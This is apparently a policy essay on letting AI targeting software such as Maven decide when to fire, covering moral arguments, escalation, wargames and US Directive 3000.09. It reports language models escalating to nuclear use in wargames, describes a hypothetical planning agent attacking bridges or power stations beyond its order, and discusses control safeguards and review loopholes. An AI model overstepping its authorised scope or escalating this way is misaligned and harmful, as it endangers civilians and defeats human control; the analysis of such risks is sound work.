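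One paper describes a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity and joins the army when his country enters a just war against them. He obeys every order and kills only lawful targets. Most people would still be disturbed by sending him, apparently because he kills for the wrong reasons. From cases like this, the paper draws the premise that an agent who decides to kill should do so for the right reasons, for instance to stop an attack on innocent people. A machine has no reasons of its own, because it doesn't hold beliefs about what counts in favour of an action. So there is something wrong with letting it make the decision, even when the decision is correct.

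A machine has no reasons for killing, unlike a racist soldier, who has bad ones. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that weapons that can't act for a wrong reason are preferable to real soldiers, who will probably act for the right reason but might not. Anyone who rejects this has to compare the machine with ideal soldiers, which no army has.

It may also be enough for the commander to have good reasons, even if the system has none. If the commander in the valley signs the order because the militia is massacring villagers, that reason seems to apply to every fighter the system kills. The same would be true if the commander had ordered shelling, and people don't object to shelling on the grounds that shells have no reasons.

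This reply works better for launchers than for people. A recognition model identifies a launcher by its shape, and being a launcher is what makes the object worth destroying. With a person, the evidence for selecting him can differ from the reason for killing him. Suppose the system selects a man because he walks a route that fighters use, carries something long and has phoned two known members of the militia. None of those facts is a reason to kill him. They only make it likely that he is a fighter, which would be a reason. The commander has a reason to trust the pattern in general but has no view about this man. An officer who reviewed the man's case might rely on the same clues, but could at least ask what else would explain them.

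James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls the argument unsound. Even if it is sound, it may not rule out the system in the valley. Purves and colleagues say that a machine's lack of reasons always counts against using it, but that a large enough moral advantage, such as far fewer mistakes, could outweigh this. Saving 50 civilians a year might be a large enough advantage.

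### The duty to reduce harm

Refusing to delegate also needs a justification if delegation would save lives. Heyns acknowledges that if robots could follow the law of war better than people do, there might be an obligation to use them. He compares this with some human rights groups' argument that a force with precise bombs should use them instead of less precise ones.

People who believe that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences often say that you may not kill one person to stop somebody else from killing five. This argument is hard to apply in the valley, because the same force does the killing either way. If it refuses the system, its own missiles kill 100 civilians instead of 50.

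Sparrow answers that comparing totals sets the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Soldiers are able to obey the law, so it is fair to expect them to do so perfectly, even if they seldom manage it. This argument is convincing when soldiers kill civilians deliberately or carelessly, but much less so for honest mistakes, which even well-meaning soldiers cannot avoid entirely. A government that sends out officers knowing that they will make about 100 such mistakes is also risking civilians' lives.

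The force may be able to get the whole reduction in wrongful deaths and still have a person judge every target. Asaro points out that if a machine distinguishes civilians from fighters better than people do, the force can use it to advise them. With a system like Maven, a commander who can refuse the software's proposals but not add targets can only lower the toll of 50, provided that the software checks again for civilians before launch.

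Removing the commander saves lives only if refusals and delays let dangerous targets escape. Suppose that waiting for approval allows five launchers a year to get away, and that each kills four people in a nearby city. Keeping the commander would then lead to 20 deaths a year. If the commander also prevents eight civilian deaths a year by refusing wrong strikes, the net loss is 12 lives. For buildings that will still be there tomorrow, waiting leads to almost no extra deaths, so the duty to reduce harm gives no reason to delegate the decision.

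The arguments above lead to different conclusions if keeping the decision with people would mean more deaths. Heyns treats his objection as overriding, so he would have to accept 12 more deaths a year, and apparently 12,000. Purves and colleagues could accept delegation at some point between the two. Their position seems more reasonable, because even if being judged by a person matters a great deal, it is hard to believe that no number of lives could matter more. But it leaves governments to decide where that point is, and a government at war will be tempted to set it low.

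Soldiers' lives count too. Bradley Strawser, one of the three philosophers behind the right-reasons argument, had argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that commanders shouldn't expose their people to lethal risks when a safer method would achieve as much. He was defending remotely piloted drones, and most of the safety he wanted comes from distance, which doesn't require a machine to decide when to fire. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) claims there are strong moral reasons to keep developing autonomous weapons but leaves open whether using them would be right overall. A government could accept both points and test a system silently for years before deciding whether to let it fire.

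The duty to reduce harm concerns total harm, not harm per strike. Heyns warns that robots might lower the number of casualties in each conflict and still raise the overall number. Suppose the system halved civilian deaths per strike for a force that had been killing 100 civilians a year. If the force then struck 2.4 times as often, as American forces did in Somalia after Maven arrived, it would kill 120 a year.

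### People, crews and empty machines

The three arguments, which rest on dignity, respect and the need for a moral reason to kill, are about killing people. They don't apply when a ship's gun destroys an incoming missile. Asaro lists defences against ballistic missiles among the borderline cases that a treaty might exempt. Heyns objects that delegation removes deliberation where it is feasible, and it isn't feasible when a missile is seven seconds away.

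A missile defence can still kill people by mistake, as Patriot did in 2003, but that is a different wrong from the one these arguments describe. The battery fired at what it had classified as a missile, so no machine had decided that the aircrew should die. The objection to such a system is that it puts pilots at too much risk, and better performance does answer that objection.

Equipment with people inside falls in between. A commander who orders the destruction of a missile launcher wants to destroy the launcher and would be just as satisfied if it were empty. Nagel's requirement is about what one person intentionally does to another, so one could argue that it doesn't apply to a death that is foreseen but not intended. That argument is weak when the crew almost always dies. Still, the crew are in danger because they operate the launcher, and the machine doesn't have to judge anyone's character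 or intentions to establish that.

The objections are therefore weak when the target is a missile or a drone with nobody aboard, stronger when it is a crewed launcher or warship, and strongest when it is a person whom software has picked out by behaviour. This ranking doesn't quite match the ICRC's proposal to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, which would permit strikes on tanks with crews inside. The ranking suggests that letting software decide when to fire will become easier to defend as armies replace crewed vehicles with uncrewed ones.

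### What the public thinks

Sparrow's argument depends on public revulsion, so surveys are direct evidence for or against it. In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter published a YouGov survey that asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war. About 55 percent were opposed, including nearly 40 percent who were strongly opposed.

Ipsos asked a similar question in 28 countries in late 2020, in an online poll of about 19,000 adults for the Stop Killer Robots campaign. It told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing autonomous weapons, described these as able to select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how people felt about their use in war. Sixty-one percent were opposed and 21 percent were in favour. Of the opponents, 66 percent, or about 40 percent of everyone asked, said that such weapons cross a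 moral line because machines shouldn't be allowed to kill. That is a large minority, but the understanding that protects the bodies of dead soldiers is nearly universal.

The poll also predates the war with Iran and the spread of chatbots, either of which could have changed people's minds. Online panels overrepresent educated city dwellers in poorer countries. Above all, the question gave no information about accuracy, so people who assumed that robots make more mistakes than soldiers were answering a different question from those who assumed the opposite.

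Experiments that supply such information get different answers. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (Horowitz, 2016) found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when told this would protect American troops, and more supportive of developing them when told other countries were doing so. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested how far Americans' attitudes depended on errors, responsibility and dignity. Attitudes depended heavily on whether people believed autonomous weapons made more errors than human-operated systems. There was limited evidence that concern for dignity led people to oppose the weapons.

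These results weaken Sparrow's argument. If much of the revulsion is a fear of mistakes, it isn't evidence that people regard killing by machine as disrespectful in itself. The results don't refute Heyns or Asaro, whose arguments don't depend on what most people think.

Public acceptance also wouldn't show that delegating the decision to fire is right. In August 1945, Gallup found that 85 percent of Americans approved of dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities, and hardly anyone thinks this settled whether the bombings were right. Pollsters asking about weapons mostly survey people in countries that might use them, while the risk falls on people elsewhere. Acceptance is better evidence of whether armed forces will delegate, since a government is more likely to delegate if voters don't mind.

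A pollster could ask the civilians in the valley whether they would prefer the system, which would kill 50 of them, or the officers, who would kill 100. Their answer would deserve more weight than the answer of voters on another continent, but it wouldn't show that the force was entitled to kill any of them.

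## Preventing escalation and action beyond orders

A missile that hits the wrong lorry kills the people in and around it. If the lorry is in a country with its own automated artillery, the mistake could also start a war before either government knows about it. A per-strike error rate is a poor measure of that danger, which depends on how many weapons share a fault and how the other side reacts.

### One flaw in a thousand strikes

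If a force carries out 1,000 strikes, each with an independent 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong target, the expected number of wrong strikes is 10. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so about 95 percent of such campaigns will have between 4 and 17 wrong strikes.

Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the latest software update makes every strike wrong. The expected number of errors is still 10, but there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. A force that compared the two systems only by average error would see no difference.

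Most real flaws would affect only some targets, such as vehicles with a raised boom. The first day of the war with Iran included more than 1,000 strikes. At that pace, if a damage assessment took 12 hours, about 500 strikes would happen before anyone saw it. A flaw that affects one target in five would make about 100 of those strikes wrong, while independent errors at a rate of 1 percent would make about five wrong.

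### A hypothetical border incident

In this invented example, Arden and Belmar are neighbours with a disputed border, and each has connected a targeting platform to its rocket artillery. Arden has a standing order to destroy any launcher near the border that seems about to fire. Both countries also have a standing order for the system to fire three rockets, each from a different launcher, at every enemy launcher that fires, to make sure of destroying it.

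| Time | What happens | What people know |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | A well-drilling lorry in Belmar raises its mast, and Arden's software marks it as a launcher about to fire | The drillers know that they are drilling a well |
| 02:02 | Arden's system fires one rocket, which kills three drillers | Arden's duty officer sees a report of a destroyed launcher |
| 02:04 | Belmar's radar traces the rocket, and its system fires three back | Belmar's duty officer knows that Arden fired first |
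| 02:06 | Arden's system fires nine | Arden's duty officer thinks the expected attack has begun |
| 02:08 | Belmar's system fires 27 | Both officers are trying to reach their ministers |
| 02:10 | Arden's system fires 81 | Arden's minister hears that Belmar has attacked |

The two sides have fired 121 rockets in eight minutes, and nobody in either government has heard about the well. Only the first rocket was aimed at the wrong target. The other 120 were aimed at launchers that had just fired, as the orders required, so a tester who graded each strike separately would find one error in 121.

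If each rocket draws *k* rockets in reply, the *n*th reply contains *k*ⁿ rockets. Here *k* is 3. When *k* is below 1 the exchange dies out, and when it is above 1 the exchange grows until somebody stops it or the rockets run out. People set *k* when they write the orders, and they can set it badly without any AI. Automation changes how long each reply takes. If Belmar's officer had needed ten minutes to approve the first reply, he would still have been deciding at 02:10, and somebody might have phoned him about the drillers.

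CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists such "flash wars" among the risks people attribute to military AI. The name recalls the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. The slide in the main futures contract ended after the Chicago exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Arden and Belmar have no equivalent authority that can pause both sides.

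An enemy could also deliberately provoke the first shot. Belmar, or a militia that wanted a war between the two countries, might park a lorry with a mast near the border so that Arden would fire on it and look like the aggressor. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes a proposal for "fog of war machines", AI systems that direct swarms of decoys to hide an army. These decoys could also cause the other side's software to report an attack that isn't happening. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that using autonomous vessels for deception could be destabilising in places like the South China Sea.

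False signals have come close to fooling people as well. The World Economic Forum (2018) recounts how, on September 26, 1983, the word "Launch" appeared in front of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer watching for American missiles. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles. Sunlight on clouds had misled the satellites. A program could apply the same reasoning if somebody had thought of it beforehand. Petrov thought of it on the spot, though another officer might have reported an attack.

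### Wargames with people

RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players commanded Chinese, American and allied forces in East Asia, with large numbers of autonomous systems on both sides. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves.

China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American side could see no point in it. The blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese ships in port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down the uncrewed ones. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets.

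RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, the Americans' inability to interpret a move chosen by a machine looks at least as important, as does the possibility that China saw little risk in attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft. Full autonomy wasn't always provocative, since China only watched when the allies set their ships' missile defences to fire automatically.

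According to the Sasakawa account, RAND judged escalation most likely when machines make the decisions for mostly human forces. Fast decisions leave less time to reconsider, and a side that loses people has more reason to retaliate. If Maven could decide when to fire, it would often be in this position, because it would give orders to crewed ships and batteries. But the game was a single exploratory exercise with technology that neither side had fielded at scale, and other players might have stopped earlier.

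### Wargames with language models

Language models can play far more games than people can. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put one model in charge of all eight countries in an invented world. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three opening situations.

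In the neutral scenario, which began without an invasion or cyberattack, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and 0.2 percent of its actions were nuclear, or roughly one per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 used no nuclear weapons in any of the three scenarios, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7 percent of its actions. These models date from 2023, so the rates are out of date, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that a model's tendency to escalate depends heavily on its training.

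Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

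At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once. Payne had included accidents, which gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating by one to three steps. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident turned it into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to how Payne's paper presents these results. At one point, the paper describes GPT as "willing" to reach that level.

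The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. Whichever side chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. A model that made concessions would usually lose territory, which may explain some of the refusal to concede. The paper also has no human comparison group playing the same games, though Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than human experts.

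War on the Rocks (2026) published a stronger objection, that games played only by AI provide little evidence about a nuclear conflict that people control. In a later article on the same site, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe their own game between two AI-run nuclear powers and conclude that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. It could be the training, the instructions or the game itself.

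The evidence is even weaker for Maven, because these models read a story about a crisis and chose a national policy, which is very different from marking launchers in drone video. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive. The games still give a reason to be cautious about testing, because a model that showed restraint in one setting behaved very differently when it faced a deadline.

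### Software that recognises and software that plans

An image-recognition model outputs only labels and scores, so it can mislabel a drilling mast as a missile, but it can't decide to widen the war. The surrounding software and the standing order determine what happens after it marks a target.

A general-purpose model that works as an agent can make a plan, use other programs and change the plan when it is blocked. Suppose its task is to stop rocket fire from a valley, and its order allows it to attack only launchers. It might calculate that destroying a bridge or disabling a power station would stop the rockets sooner. If it has access to programs that can do those things, it could act outside its order even if it identified every target correctly.

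When a commander no longer approves each target, the limits in the order are the main protection left, so a model that doesn't reliably keep to limits shouldn't have authority to fire, however accurate it is. Nobody can undo a missile strike, though people can often undo what an office assistant does outside its instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of a model after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. That finding isn't evidence about Maven's recognition software.

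A force could still let such a model propose targets if only a separate, much simpler program could send the fire command. That program would first check that the target is inside the permitted area, the order hasn't expired and the number of strikes is below the cap. It would need its own clock and position data, and the model must not be able to change its settings. The program could enforce only limits that are simple to check, so detecting that the model had wrongly labelled a lorry as a launcher would still require a tested recognition model or a person.

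### Whether rivals will delegate first

Supporters of delegation argue that a rival will do it anyway and that the slower side will lose. The Sasakawa article predicts that the side that decides faster will have an overwhelming advantage, and cites China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. But a plan to lead in AI isn't a decision to drop human approval, and the article said in 2020 that neither China nor the United States had large numbers of such machines deployed forward.

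Russia has fielded more systems that outsiders can examine, including the V2U drone, which CSIS thought had come closest to full autonomy. A RAND paper on AI and nuclear war also describes Status-6, a planned Russian nuclear drone that would cross the ocean and avoid defences by itself, because communicating under water is hard. But that autonomy would begin after launch, and the decision to launch matters most. There seems to be no public evidence that Russia or China lets a platform like Maven decide when to fire across a whole theatre.

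The speed advantage may also be smaller than supposed. When approval takes one minute and the missile's flight nearly seven, a rival that drops approval saves only about 13 percent of the total time. That saving would hardly decide a war, except in missile defence.

Neither the United States nor China can see whether the other still has a person approving strikes, so each may assume that the other does not. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. A Chinese planner could cite that as proof that the Americans will be the first to delegate firing decisions to AI. Chinese scholars also worry that AI could escalate a conflict, according to Sam Bresnick's 2024 Lawfare article, *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict? PRC Scholars Think So*.

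Limits can be worth having even if the other side refuses them. CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about uncrewed ships and aircraft near China, and Breaking Defense reports that the expert players favoured adopting new safety rules even if China rejected or broke them. In the border incident, suppose Arden alone requires a person's permission after its system has fired five rockets. Arden fires one, Belmar three, Arden four and Belmar 12. Belmar's system then has no new fire to respond to, so the exchange stops growing. Belmar has fired 15 rockets at Arden, compared with 30 by 02:10 without the cap.

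The cap is a drawback if Belmar really is invading, because Arden's artillery stops firing until an officer lifts the cap, which might take a few minutes. The cap also helps only if Belmar's system fires solely in reply, since an enemy that intends to attack won't stop just because Arden has.

### Limits that could stop a runaway exchange

If both countries had the five-rocket cap, they would fire ten rockets in total. The cap has to cover the whole force, since a limit of five for each of 100 batteries would still allow 500. It shouldn't cover interceptors that shoot down incoming rockets, because those rarely give the other side a reason to fire.

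An expiry time limits how long an outdated order can do harm, but the border incident lasted only eight minutes, and few orders would expire that quickly. An order should therefore also lapse when the situation changes, especially when the enemy fires back. Under that rule, Arden would have fired one rocket and Belmar three, and an officer in Arden would then have had to decide what to do next. If the planning software is a general-purpose model, it may be better not to tell it when the order expires, given how GPT-5.2 reacted to deadlines in Payne's games.

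A stop command is useless if jamming prevents it from arriving. A safer design lets each battery fire only if it has received permission within, say, the last two minutes. Each permission message carries a digital signature so that the enemy can't forge it. If the link fails, the battery stops firing when its last permission expires, although rockets already in the air will still land.

This lets an enemy stop the batteries from firing by jamming them. For Maven the loss is small, since it can't send strike orders through a jammed link anyway. The same safeguard would defeat the purpose of a munition that hunts warships beyond radio range. Such a munition needs a short timer and a small, fixed search area instead.

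The targeting platform should be more strictly separated from nuclear forces, with no connection through which it could launch a nuclear weapon or change a nuclear alert level. A government may be tempted to create such a connection to make its nuclear threats more credible. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can have this effect because it reduces human control.

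A standing order to destroy "any mobile launcher" could destroy part of China's nuclear force by accident, because China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead and a picture of the launcher doesn't show which one is loaded. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning the weapons that would survive an attack and could be used in reply. A country that sees those weapons being destroyed has a reason to use the rest early. Strikes on launchers that may carry nuclear warheads should therefore require high-level human approval. This removes much of the best case for letting Maven decide when to fire in a war with China or Russia, because a minute's delay matters most when the target is a mobile launcher.

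On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification, and it didn't cover conventional strikes. Neither government appears to have withdrawn it or turned it into a binding agreement.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua was less specific. It quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government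 has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments also have to decide what counts as a major action, which probably wouldn't include firing one rocket at a drilling lorry.

The United States and China are also setting up ways to talk in a crisis. In September they agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that they planned a memorandum on communication between their militaries. The Greek technology site InfoCom notes that the White House announcement gave no start date for the AI channel and didn't specify which incidents it would cover.

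Officials can't use a hotline until they know about the fighting, and Arden's minister first heard of it at 02:10, after 121 rockets. The other side may also refuse to answer. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. To gain time, a caller may falsely claim that a machine fired by mistake. The claim is easier to believe if the caller's batteries have already stopped firing, so the hotline depends on the caps and automatic stops working first.

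## Getting approval: United States policy and the companies that supply the AI

Caps on strikes and automatic stops help only if somebody can require them before a system goes into service. In the United States, a few senior Pentagon officials hold most of that power. Under Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, they can permit a weapon to choose its own targets, and they don't need a vote in Congress.

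### What the directive asks for

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike, though many people believe it does, and much of the text describes how to get approval for weapons that fire without further human input. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers who tested people for automation bias, ran the Pentagon office that receives these requests when the current version came out in January 2023. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

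The phrase "appropriate levels" has no formal definition. Tan cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that called the vagueness deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon's surroundings. That makes sense for a policy that covers both a ship's gun and a missile aimed at a house, but it also makes the standard hard to violate. The text supports an official who argues that a commander used judgement in signing a standing order for Maven, and it equally supports an opponent who argues that somebody has to look at each launcher.

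Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and procedures allow for it |
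| Control over failures | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | Safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy action | Test results, and proof that developers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

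All three officials must agree at each stage, so any one of them can block a weapon. A working group of staff from across the department advises them. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester has a representative in the group but no vote on the approval. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which has to deliver Maven, also has a representative in the group, so it would advise on whether to let Maven fire.

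An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Moving a system from the desert to the South China Sea would presumably require one. An update that improves recognition in snow but worsens it for one type of bus might not, even though it could kill more people than the move.

### Exemptions and waivers

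Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, because a person selects their targets. Operator-supervised systems are also exempt if they fire only at equipment and are used to intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or uncrewed craft. The last exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

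Phalanx and Patriot fit the exemption for defences, which covers almost all of the first of the four classes of fire decision. The case for delegation is strongest in that class, but the exemption also means that a system could repeat Patriot's mistakes of 2003 without three senior officials having reviewed it. The exemption would be hard to apply to strikes on missile launchers. A commander could claim that destroying a launcher defends the nearest base, but the text covers only "local defense" that intercepts an attack, and a strike on a launcher 100 kilometres away doesn't intercept one.

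The directive doesn't cover cyber operations. An AI agent ordered to stop rocket fire might choose to disable a power station. The directive would apply if the agent used a missile, but not if it hacked the station.

In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The policy doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The weapon must still be tested and its legality reviewed, but the senior officials no longer check that this has been done. Steve Feinberg was Deputy Secretary when he ordered Maven's expansion in March 2026, so the official expanding the programme could also have excused it from review.

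### What Maven would need

Whether automatic approval inside Maven triggers a review depends on what the software does. The table gives the author's reading of how the 2023 text applies to five possible changes.

| Change to Maven and its linked weapons | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A commander approves 40 particular launchers with one click | Semi-autonomous | No |
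| A commander approves one particular launcher, and the software picks the moment to fire | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The software fires at any launcher it finds unless an officer objects within a minute | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| The software fires at any launcher in an area until dawn, with nobody watching | Autonomous | Yes |
| The software assigns interceptors to incoming missiles, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised defence | No |

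The department could make the second change without asking anyone senior. Suppose that at noon a commander approves a strike on a launcher hidden under trees, and the software fires at six, after the launcher has driven out and parked beside families who have stopped for the night. The software has made the fire decision, as defined here, because it chose the time. But the directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon choose "when to fire", so the officials who review autonomous weapons would never be asked to review it. The first change is just as easy to make, and an officer who approves 40 targets with one click may not have looked at any of them.

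The department could try to avoid review of the standing order that lasts until dawn by arguing that Maven isn't a weapon system because it has no warhead, and that the missile battery would work exactly as before.

The directive's definitions count against this. An operator is "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", and a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. If Maven selects the launcher, no operator has selected it, so the battery no longer qualifies as semi-autonomous. The soldier who fires the missile is an operator, but carrying out an order that the software generated is not selecting a target. The directive also forbids combatant commanders to use a weapon in a way that would need approval and doesn't have it. A command could therefore break the policy by changing how it uses the battery, even if the battery's software stayed the same.

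This reading seems right, but reaching it requires working carefully through three definitions. A department in a hurry could adopt the other reading, and outsiders probably wouldn't find out.

### Two ways to mend the definitions

In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS proposes treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. Its definition covers any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. This would clearly include Maven under a standing order.

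One difficulty is that the definition would also cover a lot of other software. CSIS wants the directive to reach any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include a program that decides which battery gets ammunition first. Like the Dutch chairman's reading of the UN text, the definition depends on what the software can do, so it might already cover Maven as commanders use it today. That might be good, since officials would have to examine the system before anyone removed the commander from the decision to fire. But the same three people would also have to review a great deal of ordinary software.

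Broadening the definition need not slow adoption. CSIS wants the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, in its own exercises, and argues that indefinite caution is "not a neutral posture". It aims to bring the software into the system of testing and accountability so that the military can use it sooner.

Tan would keep the existing categories and clarify the doubtful cases. Her main example is a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks. The formation is a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous when it takes off. But the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive, and it isn't clear whether the drones are allowed to hunt them one by one. If they are, the drones, rather than a person, will have to decide which tanks belonged to the formation. Tan also wants the department to specify which category covers AI agents that plan and carry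 out several steps.

She points out that policy can matter as much as engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, has described its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with a person supervising. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same drone would be autonomous under one set of instructions and semi-autonomous under another, so a test based only on capability would not distinguish the two cases.

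A much smaller change than the CSIS definition would be enough for Maven. The directive could state that software is part of a weapon system whenever a commander uses it to select targets for that weapon. That would settle the argument about warheads without covering every program that involves ammunition. It would not fix the problem of the 40 launchers approved with one click, which concerns how carefully people review targets rather than what counts as a weapon.

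### A directive under revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, September 3, and required a review of the policy every year after that. No revised directive was public by early December, though the department may have finished one without releasing it. A law passed in December 2023 requires the department to tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so some legislators could know more than the public.

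NSPM-11 doesn't order the department to drop human approval, and it could lead to a looser or a stricter revision. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and people who want to deploy quickly could see a review by three senior officials as one of those barriers. But it also requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines robustness as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system wasn't meant for. Under a literal reading, a recognition model trained in the desert would have to work in a Baltic winter, which is more than the 2023 directive requires. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to draw up standard methods for testing national security AI, and called for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

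Gallego sent Hegseth six questions within a week of the order and asked for answers by June 26. He asked about the risk that an enemy might provoke a friendly-fire incident, and how the new directive would prevent friendly fire that results from the recommendations of decision-support systems, which would include Maven as it works now. He also asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops such weapons, had anyone assigned to study civilian harm.

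The Pentagon has already revised its targeting doctrine to anticipate a bigger role for AI. It approved the revision in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A new chapter on the future foresees a shift from systems in which a person starts the action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' own AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine doesn't supply them.

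The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That statement describes current practice, so it is compatible with the doctrine chapter, which is about the future. The chapter doesn't authorise anything by itself, but the officers who write the next procedures will work from it.

### Congress and the new command

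A directive gives limited protection because the department that must obey it can also rewrite it. Congress could make the rules harder to change by putting them into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried this in June in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft, which would write the existing review into law and require that people can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and keep a collection of reports on failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, most of which came from a Democratic bill.

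The records would be valuable because Central Command has been unable to tell which of its own strikes used AI. The duty to allow supervision might be stricter than the senators intended. Nobody can supervise or take manual control of a munition that hunts warships beyond radio range, so the law might rule out one of the more defensible kinds of delegation. A standing order for Maven, however, would be allowed as long as an officer was watching. The draft also makes the Pentagon's chief testing office responsible for ensuring that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the department's budget request for that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

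The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update its directive to address many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department. In late November the leaders of the two committees were still negotiating a common text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Most of the separate bills on military AI came from Democrats, so a delay might lead to tighter rules. Until an act passes, the directive and its waiver remain the main controls.

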